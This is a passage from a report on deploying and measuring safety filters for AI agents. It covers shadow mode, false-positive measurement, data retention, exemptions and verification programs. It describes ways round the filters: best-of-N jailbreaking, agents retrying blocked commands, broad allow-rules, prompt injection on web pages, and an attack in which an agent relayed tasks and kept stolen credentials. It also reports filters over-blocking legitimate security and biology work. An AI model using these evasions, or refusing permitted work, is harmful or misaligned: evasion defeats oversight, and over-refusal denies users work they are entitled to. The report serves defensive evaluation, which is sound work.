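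The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automated grader gave participants immediate feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a real operator could have repaired them. Still, an uneventful month in shadow mode would not have predicted the result. Shadow mode also doesn't show how many ordinary users will reword requests, approve broad exceptions or turn the filter off once it starts blocking requests, because they don't do these things in shadow mode.

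In the invented traffic, 30 days of shadow mode would spare users about 120,000 false blocks but let through about 2,500 dangerous actions that the filter had recognized. If the filter is worth enforcing, each day in shadow mode does more harm than good, and the developer accepts that in exchange for information. This tradeoff is better when another safeguard is still working, as with a single log-only policy in AgentCore.

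### DMARC and the risk of never enforcing

E-mail has had a standard form of shadow mode for over a decade, and many organizations have never moved beyond it. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) targets messages forged to look as if they come from a domain such as example.com. The domain's owner publishes a policy for messages that fail authentication, and receiving mail servers decide how far to follow it. The shadow mode is the policy "none", with which the owner requests no change in how servers treat these messages. With "quarantine", the owner marks them as suspicious, and with "reject", the owner treats the failure as a clear sign that they are not valid.

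Owners usually start with "none" so that they can find legitimate mail that would fail, according to *RFC 9989*, the current version of the standard (Herr and Levine, 2026). Receivers can send them regular reports of the mail that uses their domain, and these often reveal such messages, for example from a forgotten server or an outside company. The owner must fix these before enforcing, which can take many months, depending on how often the domain sends mail. *RFC 9989* advises owners whose users post to mailing lists to avoid "reject". Any who still want it should first spend at least a month at "none" and an equally long period at "quarantine", comparing the results.

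Mailing lists also show that enforcement can have effects that monitoring doesn't reveal. Forwarding a message through a list can break its authentication, which leads a subscriber's mail server to reject it. The list's software then treats the rejection as a sign that the subscriber's address no longer works and removes it, so one person's strict policy can cause another person to be unsubscribed.

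Most owners who publish a policy stay at "none". In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin scanned the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found that 458,467 published a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those enforced quarantine or rejection for all failing mail, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found that 29.2% of 1.8 million domains were at "none" and 22.9% enforced a stricter policy. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but its figures agree reasonably well with Berezin's.

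Some of these owners have good reasons to wait, including the mailing-list problem. Many others aren't monitoring anything. Berezin found 90,746 domains, about a fifth of those with a record, whose record contained only the policy "none" and no address for reports. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record in 2024, and Berezin argues that many owners did the minimum and stopped. Teams could do the same if their company required a safety filter but accepted one in log-only mode. A fixed end date for log-only mode helps only if someone is responsible for then enforcing, revising or removing the filter.

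DMARC once let domain owners move out of monitoring gradually by asking receivers to apply the stricter policy to a chosen percentage of failing messages. Herr and Levine report that receivers usually applied the percentage inaccurately unless it was 0 or 100, and that the errors varied widely between implementations. The 2026 standard replaces the percentage with a test flag. Owners use it to ask receivers to apply the policy one level below the published one, so that "reject" becomes "quarantine" and "quarantine" becomes "none".

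The percentage setting failed because it relied on many independent mail systems to apply it. An agent developer who runs the filter can apply a percentage accurately, but has to choose whether it covers actions, sessions or users. If the filter enforces its decisions on a random 10% of actions, an agent that retries a blocked command has a 90% chance of getting it through. Assigning whole sessions or users to enforcement avoids this, because enforcement then applies to the retry too.

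## Collecting the data and paying for it in privacy

A developer can measure a filter's errors only from records of what people and their agents were doing, whether the filter runs in shadow mode or blocks actions. Those records can contain source code, medical files or a company's plans, so the developer has to decide how much of them to keep.

### What each measurement needs

Calculating a flag rate takes only the number of flags and the number of actions. Calculating a false positive rate also requires someone to read flagged actions and judge which were harmless. To find misuse spread over several sessions, the developer has to keep the sessions and link them.

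| Data kept | What the developer can learn | Who is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts of flags and actions | The flag rate, and sudden changes in it | Almost nobody, unless a count covers a very small group |
| Each decision with its score, time and account, but no content | Which customers get the most flags, and whether flags cluster | Account holders, through the pattern and subjects of their work |
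| The content of flagged actions, with enough of the session to judge them | Precision and, together with the counts, the false positive rate | Flagged users, most of them harmless, and anyone whose data their agents handled |
| The content of a random sample of unflagged actions | A rough limit on the miss rate | Users who did nothing to attract attention |
| All content, linked across sessions and accounts for weeks | Misuse spread over many requests, and how a revised filter would have treated past traffic | Every user, and everyone their agents read about |

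The first two rows are telemetry, the usage records that a developer collects to see how a filter behaves. Anthropic's *Visibility*, training material for companies that use Claude, describes telemetry as "how it's running" and content records as "what was said". Telemetry can still be revealing. For example, an outsider might infer what a drug company is researching from a run of biology flags on its account.

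Reading flagged actions exposes far more private information. To decide whether a user authorized a deletion, a reviewer needs the user's earlier messages and sometimes most of the session. If the agent was repairing a hospital's billing software, the session may contain the names of patients who have never dealt with the developer. At a precision of 2%, 98 of every 100 flagged actions are harmless, so most of this reading also intrudes on people who did nothing wrong.

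In the European Union, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A related principle limits how long an organization may keep the data in a form that identifies people. Neither principle forbids keeping records for security, but a developer must be able to explain why a less revealing option in the table would not have been enough.

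A sample of the data is often enough to measure false positives. In the invented example used earlier, agents take 30 million actions in 30 days and the filter flags about 122,000 of them. As in shadow mode, reviewers need to label only a sample of those flags, plus some unflagged actions as a rough check on misses. The developer doesn't need the other actions for either purpose, so the case for keeping everything depends on misuse that is visible only across many requests.

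### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic made that case in June 2026. Until then, some organizations used its models under zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from June 9 the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered its Mythos-class models, its most capable tier, which includes Fable 5. The rule made no difference to consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

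One of Anthropic's examples was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the filter (an invented figure) and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A filter that examines each request separately cannot detect that the requests form a series.

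Anthropic can sometimes notice such an attack without the content, because it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. Nearly 300 flags from one account should stand out. But without the content, it can't examine the request that succeeded. Flags also don't help when each request in an attack looks harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* gives the example of a stolen access key, which produces requests that look ordinary one at a time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more elaborate operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

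By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. A false positive could therefore reduce a user's privacy as well as waste their time, because Anthropic might keep the harmless conversation for longer and have someone read it.

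The retention notice gave detecting misuse as the reason for the rule and did not mention false positives, but the same access lets reviewers find them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that people who review flags add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

Many regulated companies said they could not use the models on these terms. Adding another company that stores their data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that someone should review flags, but wanted their own staff to do it, who already had the training and clearance.

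Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company acknowledged a risk to its business but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

On August 19 OpenAI previewed an alternative for these customers, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the system was ready. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) describes this as Anthropic backing away after pressure from enterprises.

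The public beta of Anthropic's system opened on November 23, so the company went nearly three months without records it had called essential in August. It may have thought these customers were unlikely to misuse the models, or decided that losing their business would be worse than a temporary gap in detection.

### How the two systems work

Both systems separate storing the data from searching it. The customer keeps the conversations or the keys to them, and the provider's software searches the conversations for patterns. As an example of such a pattern, an OpenAI executive described to Axios someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

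The table draws on OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, Pogorelec's report, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the conversations are | In storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's own cloud account |
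| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer |
| Who searches the content | Automated systems | Automated systems, which Amazon or Google runs on some platforms |
| What an alert contains | Full details for the customer; only category and severity for OpenAI | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or responses |
| Who reviews the flagged content | The customer, who may share it with OpenAI | The customer, who reports back to Anthropic |
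| Status in late November 2026 | An option for approved customers | A public beta for eligible customers |

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation listed the system among its data controls, provided a setup guide, and referred readers to the white paper. Anthropic's beta covered its own platform and its services on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the keys, and exclude human review by Anthropic. Excluding human review departs from Anthropic's usual practice, which *Building safeguards for Claude* describes as a combination of automated systems and human review.

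Holding the keys gives a customer less control than it might seem. In OpenAI's separate key-management product, one key encrypts the data, and a master key in the customer's cloud account encrypts that key. OpenAI's software can read the data only after the customer's key service unlocks the first key. The customer can cut off access by refusing to unlock it, but once it is unlocked, the software works with readable text. Any automated search that uses ordinary encryption has the same limitation. Whether staff can also see the decrypted text depends on how the provider has built the system.

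Customers therefore need a way to check the provider's promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs software in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which software is running. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining problems. Updates are especially difficult in a staged rollout because the developer keeps revising the filter and the customer has to verify each revision.

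OpenAI has also kept the right to use more intrusive arrangements, and can notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for zero data retention. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

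### What the developer can learn when only the customer reads the flags

OpenAI can count its alerts by category and severity without reading any conversations. If alerts suddenly double after a new version of the filter, or one customer has fifty times as many as similar companies, something is probably wrong. The counts don't show whether the problem is the filter or the customer's traffic, so OpenAI depends on what customers choose to tell it.

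Customer reports can be a badly unrepresentative sample of a filter's alerts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter raises 1,000 alerts, of which 900, or 90%, are false. If customers mostly write in to complain, they might report 270 of the false alerts and five of the correct ones, and 98% of the filter's alerts would appear to be false. If they close most false alerts without reporting them and mostly report real incidents, they might report 45 false alerts and 60 correct ones, and the apparent figure would be 43%.

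A developer can reduce this bias by choosing the alerts itself, for example by picking a random 5% and asking customers for a one-word verdict on each, with no content attached. The possible verdicts should separate false alarms from correct alerts about harmless activity, such as the work of security testers the customer had hired.

Even then, the verdicts would come from people with their own interests. A security team may not want to tell a supplier that an employee misused the supplier's product, and a busy team may answer without looking at the alert. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue, and a small company may have nobody to do it.

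The developer also can't learn from a verdict how to fix the filter. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers use the stored data to train classifiers. A customer whose legitimate work keeps raising alerts may therefore have to send the developer an example. The customer could replace the real names and data with invented ones, and the developer could check whether the filter still flags the example. If it doesn't, the removed details were part of the cause, and the customer has to decide whether to reveal some of them.

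OpenAI can use an alert to decide whether to take action against a customer, without seeing the content behind it. The customer can appeal and explain the activity. Sharing the relevant content with OpenAI is optional, but a wrongly flagged customer may feel pressure to do it. A law firm that can't disclose its client's documents will find it harder to clear itself than a company with less sensitive records.

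Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that detecting misuse from such signals is feasible but verifying it is difficult. He thinks zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. The developer can likewise still measure false positives, but how well depends on how much its customers cooperate.

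### Samples from people who agreed to share

Another solution is to read only the sessions of people who have given permission. Anthropic's analysis of auto mode in real Claude Code sessions, for example, relied on accounts that had opted in to data use. This respects users' choices and gives reviewers the full content. The measured rate is accurate for people who opted in, but it may not apply to everyone else, because they may do different work.

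Let c be the share of harmless actions that come from consenting accounts, f₁ the false positive rate on those actions, and f₂ the rate on the rest. Then:

true overall rate = c × f₁ + (1 − c) × f₂

error from using only the consenting accounts = (1 − c) × (f₁ − f₂)

Suppose consenting accounts produce 20% of the harmless actions and have a false positive rate of 0.4%, while the rate on the other 80% is 1.2%. The true overall rate is 1.04%, more than two and a half times the 0.4% the developer measures. Reading more sessions from the same accounts won't reduce this error, because the sample size doesn't appear in the second formula.

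The error could go in either direction. Banks and hospitals are probably less likely than individual programmers to share their sessions, and they often have in-house tools that are new to a filter. Abbasi and colleagues found that hiding tool names more than tripled one detector's false positive rate, so leaving these organizations out could make a filter look better than it is. But individuals may give vaguer instructions than employees who follow a set procedure, and vague instructions also cause false alarms.

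Developers sometimes correct such a sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. If financial companies make up 10% of the traffic but 2% of the sample, each of their actions counts five times. This works only if some financial companies consented and those companies resemble the ones that didn't.

Flag counts from all accounts can at least limit the error. In the example, suppose the developer can't read the other accounts' sessions but knows that the filter flags 1.3% of their actions. If harmful actions are rare, the false positive rate for those accounts can't be much higher than 1.3%, so the overall false positive rate is at most about 1.1%. If the two groups have similar flag rates, the consenting sample is more likely to be typical, though one group could still have more attacks and fewer false alarms.

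Even a compulsory retention rule can produce a selective sample. Under Anthropic's 30-day policy, organizations that used its platform directly turned on retention for individual workspaces and could leave zero data retention in place elsewhere. A company could use Fable 5 for ordinary programming and keep its most sensitive projects on an older model. Anthropic would then have complete records of the Fable 5 traffic, but those records would not include the company's most sensitive work.

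### Less revealing methods

A developer can collect counts from every customer without storing any text, and can break them down by type of action, filter version or industry. It has to choose these categories in advance, because it can't recount records it never kept. Counts for small groups can also reveal what individuals do. If only one chemist at a company uses an agent, the company's count of chemistry flags describes that person's work. Hiding all counts below, say, 20 users would protect the chemist, but could also hide the specialists who get the most false alarms.

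A developer could limit retention by having reviewers label flagged actions within three days, then deleting the content and keeping only the label, the score and the filter's version. That is enough to calculate a false positive rate. But the developer can't test a revised filter on the deleted cases to see whether it fixes them, or investigate a complaint that arrives a month later. Attackers can also wait for a short retention window to pass. Anthropic has not disclosed how far back Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks, which makes waiting harder for an attacker but prevents customers from judging what the system would miss. Help Net Security notes that the company did not argue that the earlier rule had to be exactly 30 days.

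**Automated summaries.** A model can summarize a session without names or code, and a human reviewer can judge the summary instead of the full text. This hides a lot of private detail, but the right verdict may depend on the user's exact words. For example, the summary "The user asked for a cleanup and the agent deleted shared branches" omits whether the user had named those branches. The summarizing model may also repeat the filter's mistake, especially if both are versions of the same model. To measure how often summaries change the verdict, reviewers can judge a set of consenting users' sessions twice, once from the summary and once from the full text.

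A developer can go further and replace the human reader with a second automated check. Under its Private Retention arrangement, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated safety review. These are roughly the records a developer needs to estimate false positives and check for misses. But if no person reads any of them, the developer can measure only how often two automated systems agree.

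**User reports.** A button marked "this block was a mistake" reveals nothing about people who don't press it, and those who do can decide what to attach. It works only when users can see the block, so it produces nothing in shadow mode and very little from agents that run unattended overnight. Many users will work around a block without reporting it. If the reports are honest, there are at least as many false positives as reports, and a rise in reports is a useful warning. Some won't be honest, because attackers can report correct blocks as mistakes, hoping the developer will loosen the filter.

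### Who else can reach the stored data

A court can prevent a developer from deleting its records on schedule. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to retain all its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, according to *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures* (2026), a digest of news coverage. The order came in a copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* had brought, and was unrelated to safety filters. OpenAI objected that keeping the logs indefinitely created privacy and security risks. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September, but for several months its users could not rely on the deletion policy they had agreed to.

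OpenAI said that the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had stored none of their conversations. But zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers Claude Code, allows the company to store prompts and responses where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and staff review them by hand.

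The new systems change who would receive such an order. To use Private Safety Processing with zero data retention, a customer has to set up its own storage for conversations it may not have kept before. A court could order the customer to preserve or hand over that archive, and an intruder could steal it. Under the GDPR, the customer also needs its own justification for holding any personal data in the archive.

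## Limiting where the filter applies

A filter that examines fewer actions makes fewer mistakes and creates fewer sensitive records. Developers of an unproven filter therefore often restrict it to part of an agent's work, or exempt the customers and tasks it is most likely to misjudge. As a result, some harmful actions will go unexamined.

Let e be the share of harmless actions that are exempt and h the share of harmful ones. If the filter has a false positive rate FPR and a miss rate m on everything else, then:

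overall false positive rate = (1 − e) × FPR

overall miss rate = h + (1 − h) × m

A good exemption covers a part of the traffic where harmless actions are common and dangerous ones are unusually rare. In the invented traffic used earlier, the filter makes about 4,000 false blocks and catches 83 of 100 dangerous actions. Suppose an exemption covers half of the harmless actions but only five of the dangerous ones. False blocks fall to 2,000 and catches to about 79, so the developer avoids about 480 false blocks for each catch it gives up. If the exemption also covered half of the dangerous actions, the developer would avoid only 48 false blocks per lost catch, no better than switching the filter off for a random half of the traffic.

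Developers can draw the limit by website, by tool or action, by customer, or by subject.

| Limit | Who usually keeps the list | What happens to a case not on it | How the list goes stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website | The agent's developer, the user or an employer | The agent asks first or stays away | A site changes hands or starts showing text from strangers |
| Tool or action | The developer, with additions by users and administrators | The filter examines it | A tool gains new powers, or a trusted destination becomes public |
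| Customer | The developer, after checking applicants | The customer gets the standard filter | Staff leave, passwords leak, or the customer takes on different work |
| Subject | The developer | The filter leaves it alone | Research moves on, or a new model becomes dangerous in another field |

A missing entry has the opposite effect in the last row. Forgetting to list a trusted website or customer causes an unnecessary check, and someone will probably complain, but forgetting to list a dangerous subject lets harmful requests through, and there may be no complaints.

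### Tools and environments in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode runs read-only tools, such as file search, without checking them with its classifier. It also exempts edits to files inside the project, because users can review and undo them through version control. A read can still expose a password to the agent, but the classifier examines any later action that would send the password elsewhere.

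The classifier also needs information about which destinations belong to the user's organization. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it initially trusts only the working folder and the servers already linked to the project's code repository, and treats any other destination as a place where data might leak. A company that has just adopted auto mode can therefore get false alarms when an agent saves a file to the team's own cloud storage.

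Administrators and users can reduce false positives by describing trusted repositories, domains and storage in plain language, as they would to a new engineer. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's code-hosting account and main internal services, which resolves the most common false positives, and adding the rest as blocks occur. The classifier ignores any such list in the project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who could change the project could exempt themselves.

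Developers can add to the administrator's list but can't remove entries from it. However, an exception they add can override one of the organization's ordinary blocking rules. To set a limit that nobody can loosen, an administrator has to add a separate deny rule, which Claude Code applies before running the classifier.

After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft the list for a user who has none. It reads the project's files and the destinations in the agent's recent commands, then shows a draft that the user accepts or discards as a whole. This saves work, but the draft can include a destination because the agent used it before, even if nobody decided it was safe. Users who approve permission prompts without reading them may well accept the draft the same way.

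These lists can become outdated in ways that are hard to notice. A custom list replaces Anthropic's built-in one unless the user includes a marker that keeps the built-in entries and any later updates to them. The drafting command leaves this marker out of the list of trusted destinations because it copies the built-in entries there instead, so that list won't pick up later changes.

A list of sensitive systems can also reduce protection if it goes out of date. By default, auto mode takes extra care with any server whose name suggests that it is in production, meaning that real customers depend on it. Once an administrator names particular servers, auto mode takes extra care with only those. If the company later adds a production server and nobody updates the list, the new server has less protection than it would with no list.

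### How users' own lists grow

Claude Code users can also write allow-rules, which let chosen shell commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one. It reported that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

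Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had one that permitted nearly anything. In the second, about half of rule-writers did, which is 24% of all active users. Either figure is high for a setting that removes most of the protection.

Lists like these tend to grow because users add a rule when its absence interrupts them but don't notice the rules they no longer need.

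Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is running, including "allow any Python command", because they would let most actions skip the classifier. These rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Narrow rules, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, still apply in auto mode. A narrow rule can allow a harmful command that its author didn't foresee. Users worried about this can have the classifier check every shell command, which adds a short wait each time. Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, no longer relies on hand-written lists of permitted commands.

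### An independent test of auto mode's exemptions

The test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues provides the clearest evidence of the harm an exemption can cause. Their 128 ambiguous prompts covered four maintenance jobs: deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they described the target, how many items they might cover, and whether a mistake would affect a low-risk or a high-risk system. Ji and colleagues applied a fixed rule that the user had authorized only the items matching the ticket number, owner and environment in the prompt.

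A language model judged whether each of the 253 actions that changed something followed the rule, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with the model on 44. The table separates the actions the classifier examined from the exempt file edits, and its counts come from the paper's second version, dated April 28, 2026.

| | Examined by the classifier | Exempt file edits | All actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
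| Harmful, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Harmful, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Harmless, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Harmless, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |
| Miss rate | 70.3% | 100% | 81.0% |
| False positive rate | 31.9% | 0% | 19.8% |

Edits were exempt from the classifier. They made up 36.8% of the actions and accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. If the classifier had examined the edits and judged them as accurately as the other actions, it would have caught about 15 more harmful actions and blocked about 13 more harmless ones. Removing the exemption would therefore have helped, but the miss rate would still have been about 70%.

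The exemption relies on someone being able to review an edit before it matters, which is a reasonable expectation for most source code. But in this test, the project folders also held files recording the state of running systems, so changing a file could have immediate consequences. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the filter. Developers who exempt a tool should check what it can affect in the projects where people will use it, because a tool that is harmless in one project can be dangerous in another.

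The 81% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from accidental overreach in real work. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the user's authorization hard to judge, and their figure includes the exempt edits. Their result also depends heavily on one of the four jobs. Clearing out stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, and the miss rate on the other three jobs was 64%. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model and given it more information, so the test doesn't measure the current version.

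The filter made little difference to how often the agent finished a task safely. The agent did so on 38 of the 128 prompts without auto mode and 42 with it. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to correct blocks during service restarts, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19. But they counted only one correct block in that group, so variation between runs may explain much of the gain.

Enforcing the filter only on high-risk systems would have kept 19 of the 27 correct blocks and 16 of the 22 false ones in this test. Precision would have stayed at about 55%, although each correct block on a high-risk system probably prevents more harm.

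### Websites

Limits by website matter most for browser agents, which read pages and click or type on them for the user. Any page can contain a prompt injection, and the agent may be logged in to the user's accounts while it reads. Most of these limits restrict the agent rather than the filter. If an agent can't open banking sites, the filter's accuracy on those sites matters less.

When Anthropic previewed its Claude extension for the Chrome browser in August 2025, users could grant or revoke access site by site. Anthropic also blocked some categories of sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Even on permitted sites, the extension asked users before taking risky actions such as publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

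In December 2025, Google described a different arrangement for Gemini in Chrome, which limits the agent by origin (roughly, a site's address). For each task, the browser keeps a set of origins that the agent may read and a smaller set where it may also click and type. A separate check determines whether a new origin is relevant to the task before adding it, and Google keeps untrusted page content away from that check so that a malicious page can't influence the result. The browser also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones.

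Permissions tied to a task have less time to go stale than permissions a user grants once and forgets. However, the relevance check can make mistakes, and wrongly excluding a site may stop the task. A permanent list is more predictable, but even a trustworthy site can carry hostile text. For example, a well-run webmail service can display messages from anyone.

There is little public evidence on how much these limits help. The prompt-injection comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used the testers' own browser connection. Anthropic notes that the comparison excluded the safeguards built into both companies' Chrome extensions.

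### Subjects

Limiting a filter by subject is less exact than limiting it to a list of websites. Software can compare a web address with a list, but deciding whether a question is about biology takes a classifier, which makes mistakes near the boundary. Narrowing the list of subjects spares people whose work is clearly outside it from false positives, but does much less for people whose work is near the boundary.

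The boundary can also divide the work of a single profession. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), people may use this model to find weaknesses in software but not to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a weakness. Fable 5.1 sends requests for exploits to a less capable Opus model, along with requests for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. A security engineer often has to try an exploit to learn whether a weakness is real, so one job can cross the boundary several times.

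The filters still send biology research and development questions to Opus models because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic confirmed in August that this included professional drug development.

### Verified customers

Some people have good reasons to do exactly what a filter is meant to block. If a hired security tester asks for an exploit, the filter identifies the request correctly but has no information about who sent it, so the resulting flag is a benign trigger. Verification programs check customers in advance and loosen the filter for those who pass.

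In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security work and acknowledged that the filters on its generally available models block most such work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*). The table draws on the program's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
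| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

All applicants verify their identity and describe their work. For Defense Access, an organization must also use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys, the credentials that let its software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, it will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys. Rules like these matter because anyone who steals an exempt customer's key also gets the exemption.

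Red Team Access requires evidence of professional testing. A small firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document or client reference. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do at the level below, and Anthropic reviews their applications with the US government.

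Approval loosens only the cybersecurity filters, covers one organization's account, and applies only to internal work unless the customer gets separate approval to serve clients. Large customers can restrict the access to particular roles or workspaces, but on a Team plan every user gets the access, including people who don't do security work. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

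Approved customers still run into false positives. In a September letter to one participant, Anthropic (2026) advised checking that the approval was on the right account and covered the work, then reporting the block through a form. Anthropic added that certain work, including ransomware development, stays blocked for everyone.

The entry conditions also draw complaints. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they were working on. Claude found a problem that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for a decision, handing over a passport or other ID, accepting data retention and possibly being turned down anyway. An open model with fewer restrictions confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

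This is one angry account, and the engineer doesn't mention having applied. The objection about data retention is only partly right. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention, but those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can now keep zero retention for internal work in the program. Still, the account illustrates a weakness of verification. Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require the program, but people who get blocked while doing it must apply or go elsewhere.

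Life scientists have had fewer options. In September, Anthropic described a Life Sciences Verification Program that would give vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser filters for their field. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and expected to open enrollment to scientists soon, but the announcement gave no detailed entry conditions. Only certain US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 then. Anthropic likewise limits the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations in its verification programs (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

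OpenAI has a comparable program for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. The company considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Verification tends to help established organizations first, because a scientist at a small company without such an agreement may be just as trustworthy as one at a large institute but is harder for a developer to check.

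### Granting, dating and reviewing an exemption

Suppose a team has agreed to delete several hundred abandoned branches from its shared server over two weeks, but the filter keeps blocking the agent from deleting them. The team could handle a request for an exemption as follows.

1. Collect the blocked actions and confirm that they were harmless. If the filter misread the commands, report the error to its developer as well, because an exemption only hides it.
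2. Choose the smallest exemption that solves the problem. For a single deletion, Anthropic advises stating the intention plainly and letting the agent retry. Here the team needs a rule, which should cover the agreed branches in one repository and not deletion in general.
3. Estimate what the exemption would let through. Run past incidents and planted dangerous cases against the proposed rule, including attempts to delete branches that the team wants to keep.
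4. Have someone other than the requester approve it. Record the reason, the exact scope, the people and accounts it covers, and an owner who will answer for it.
5. Set an end date, here two weeks away, after which the exemption lapses unless the owner renews it. A permanent need, such as access to the company's own code server, can have a longer term but should still have a date.
6. Keep the filter running in shadow mode on the exempt actions where the software allows it, and label a sample of its flags.
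7. Review the exemption early if something it depends on changes, for example if the repository becomes public, the tool gains new functions, the owner leaves or the developer releases a new version of the filter.
8. At the end date, replay recent exempt actions through the current filter. If it no longer flags the harmless ones, remove the exemption. If it still does, renew the exemption only for the actions people actually used.

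## Launching with a broad filter and narrowing it

An exemption loosens a filter for particular customers or tasks. Anthropic has also loosened the filters on its Fable models for everyone, after deliberately starting with very broad ones.

### The Fable filters from June to November 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its safety filters sent most biology and chemistry requests and many cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and promised to reduce false positives after launch.

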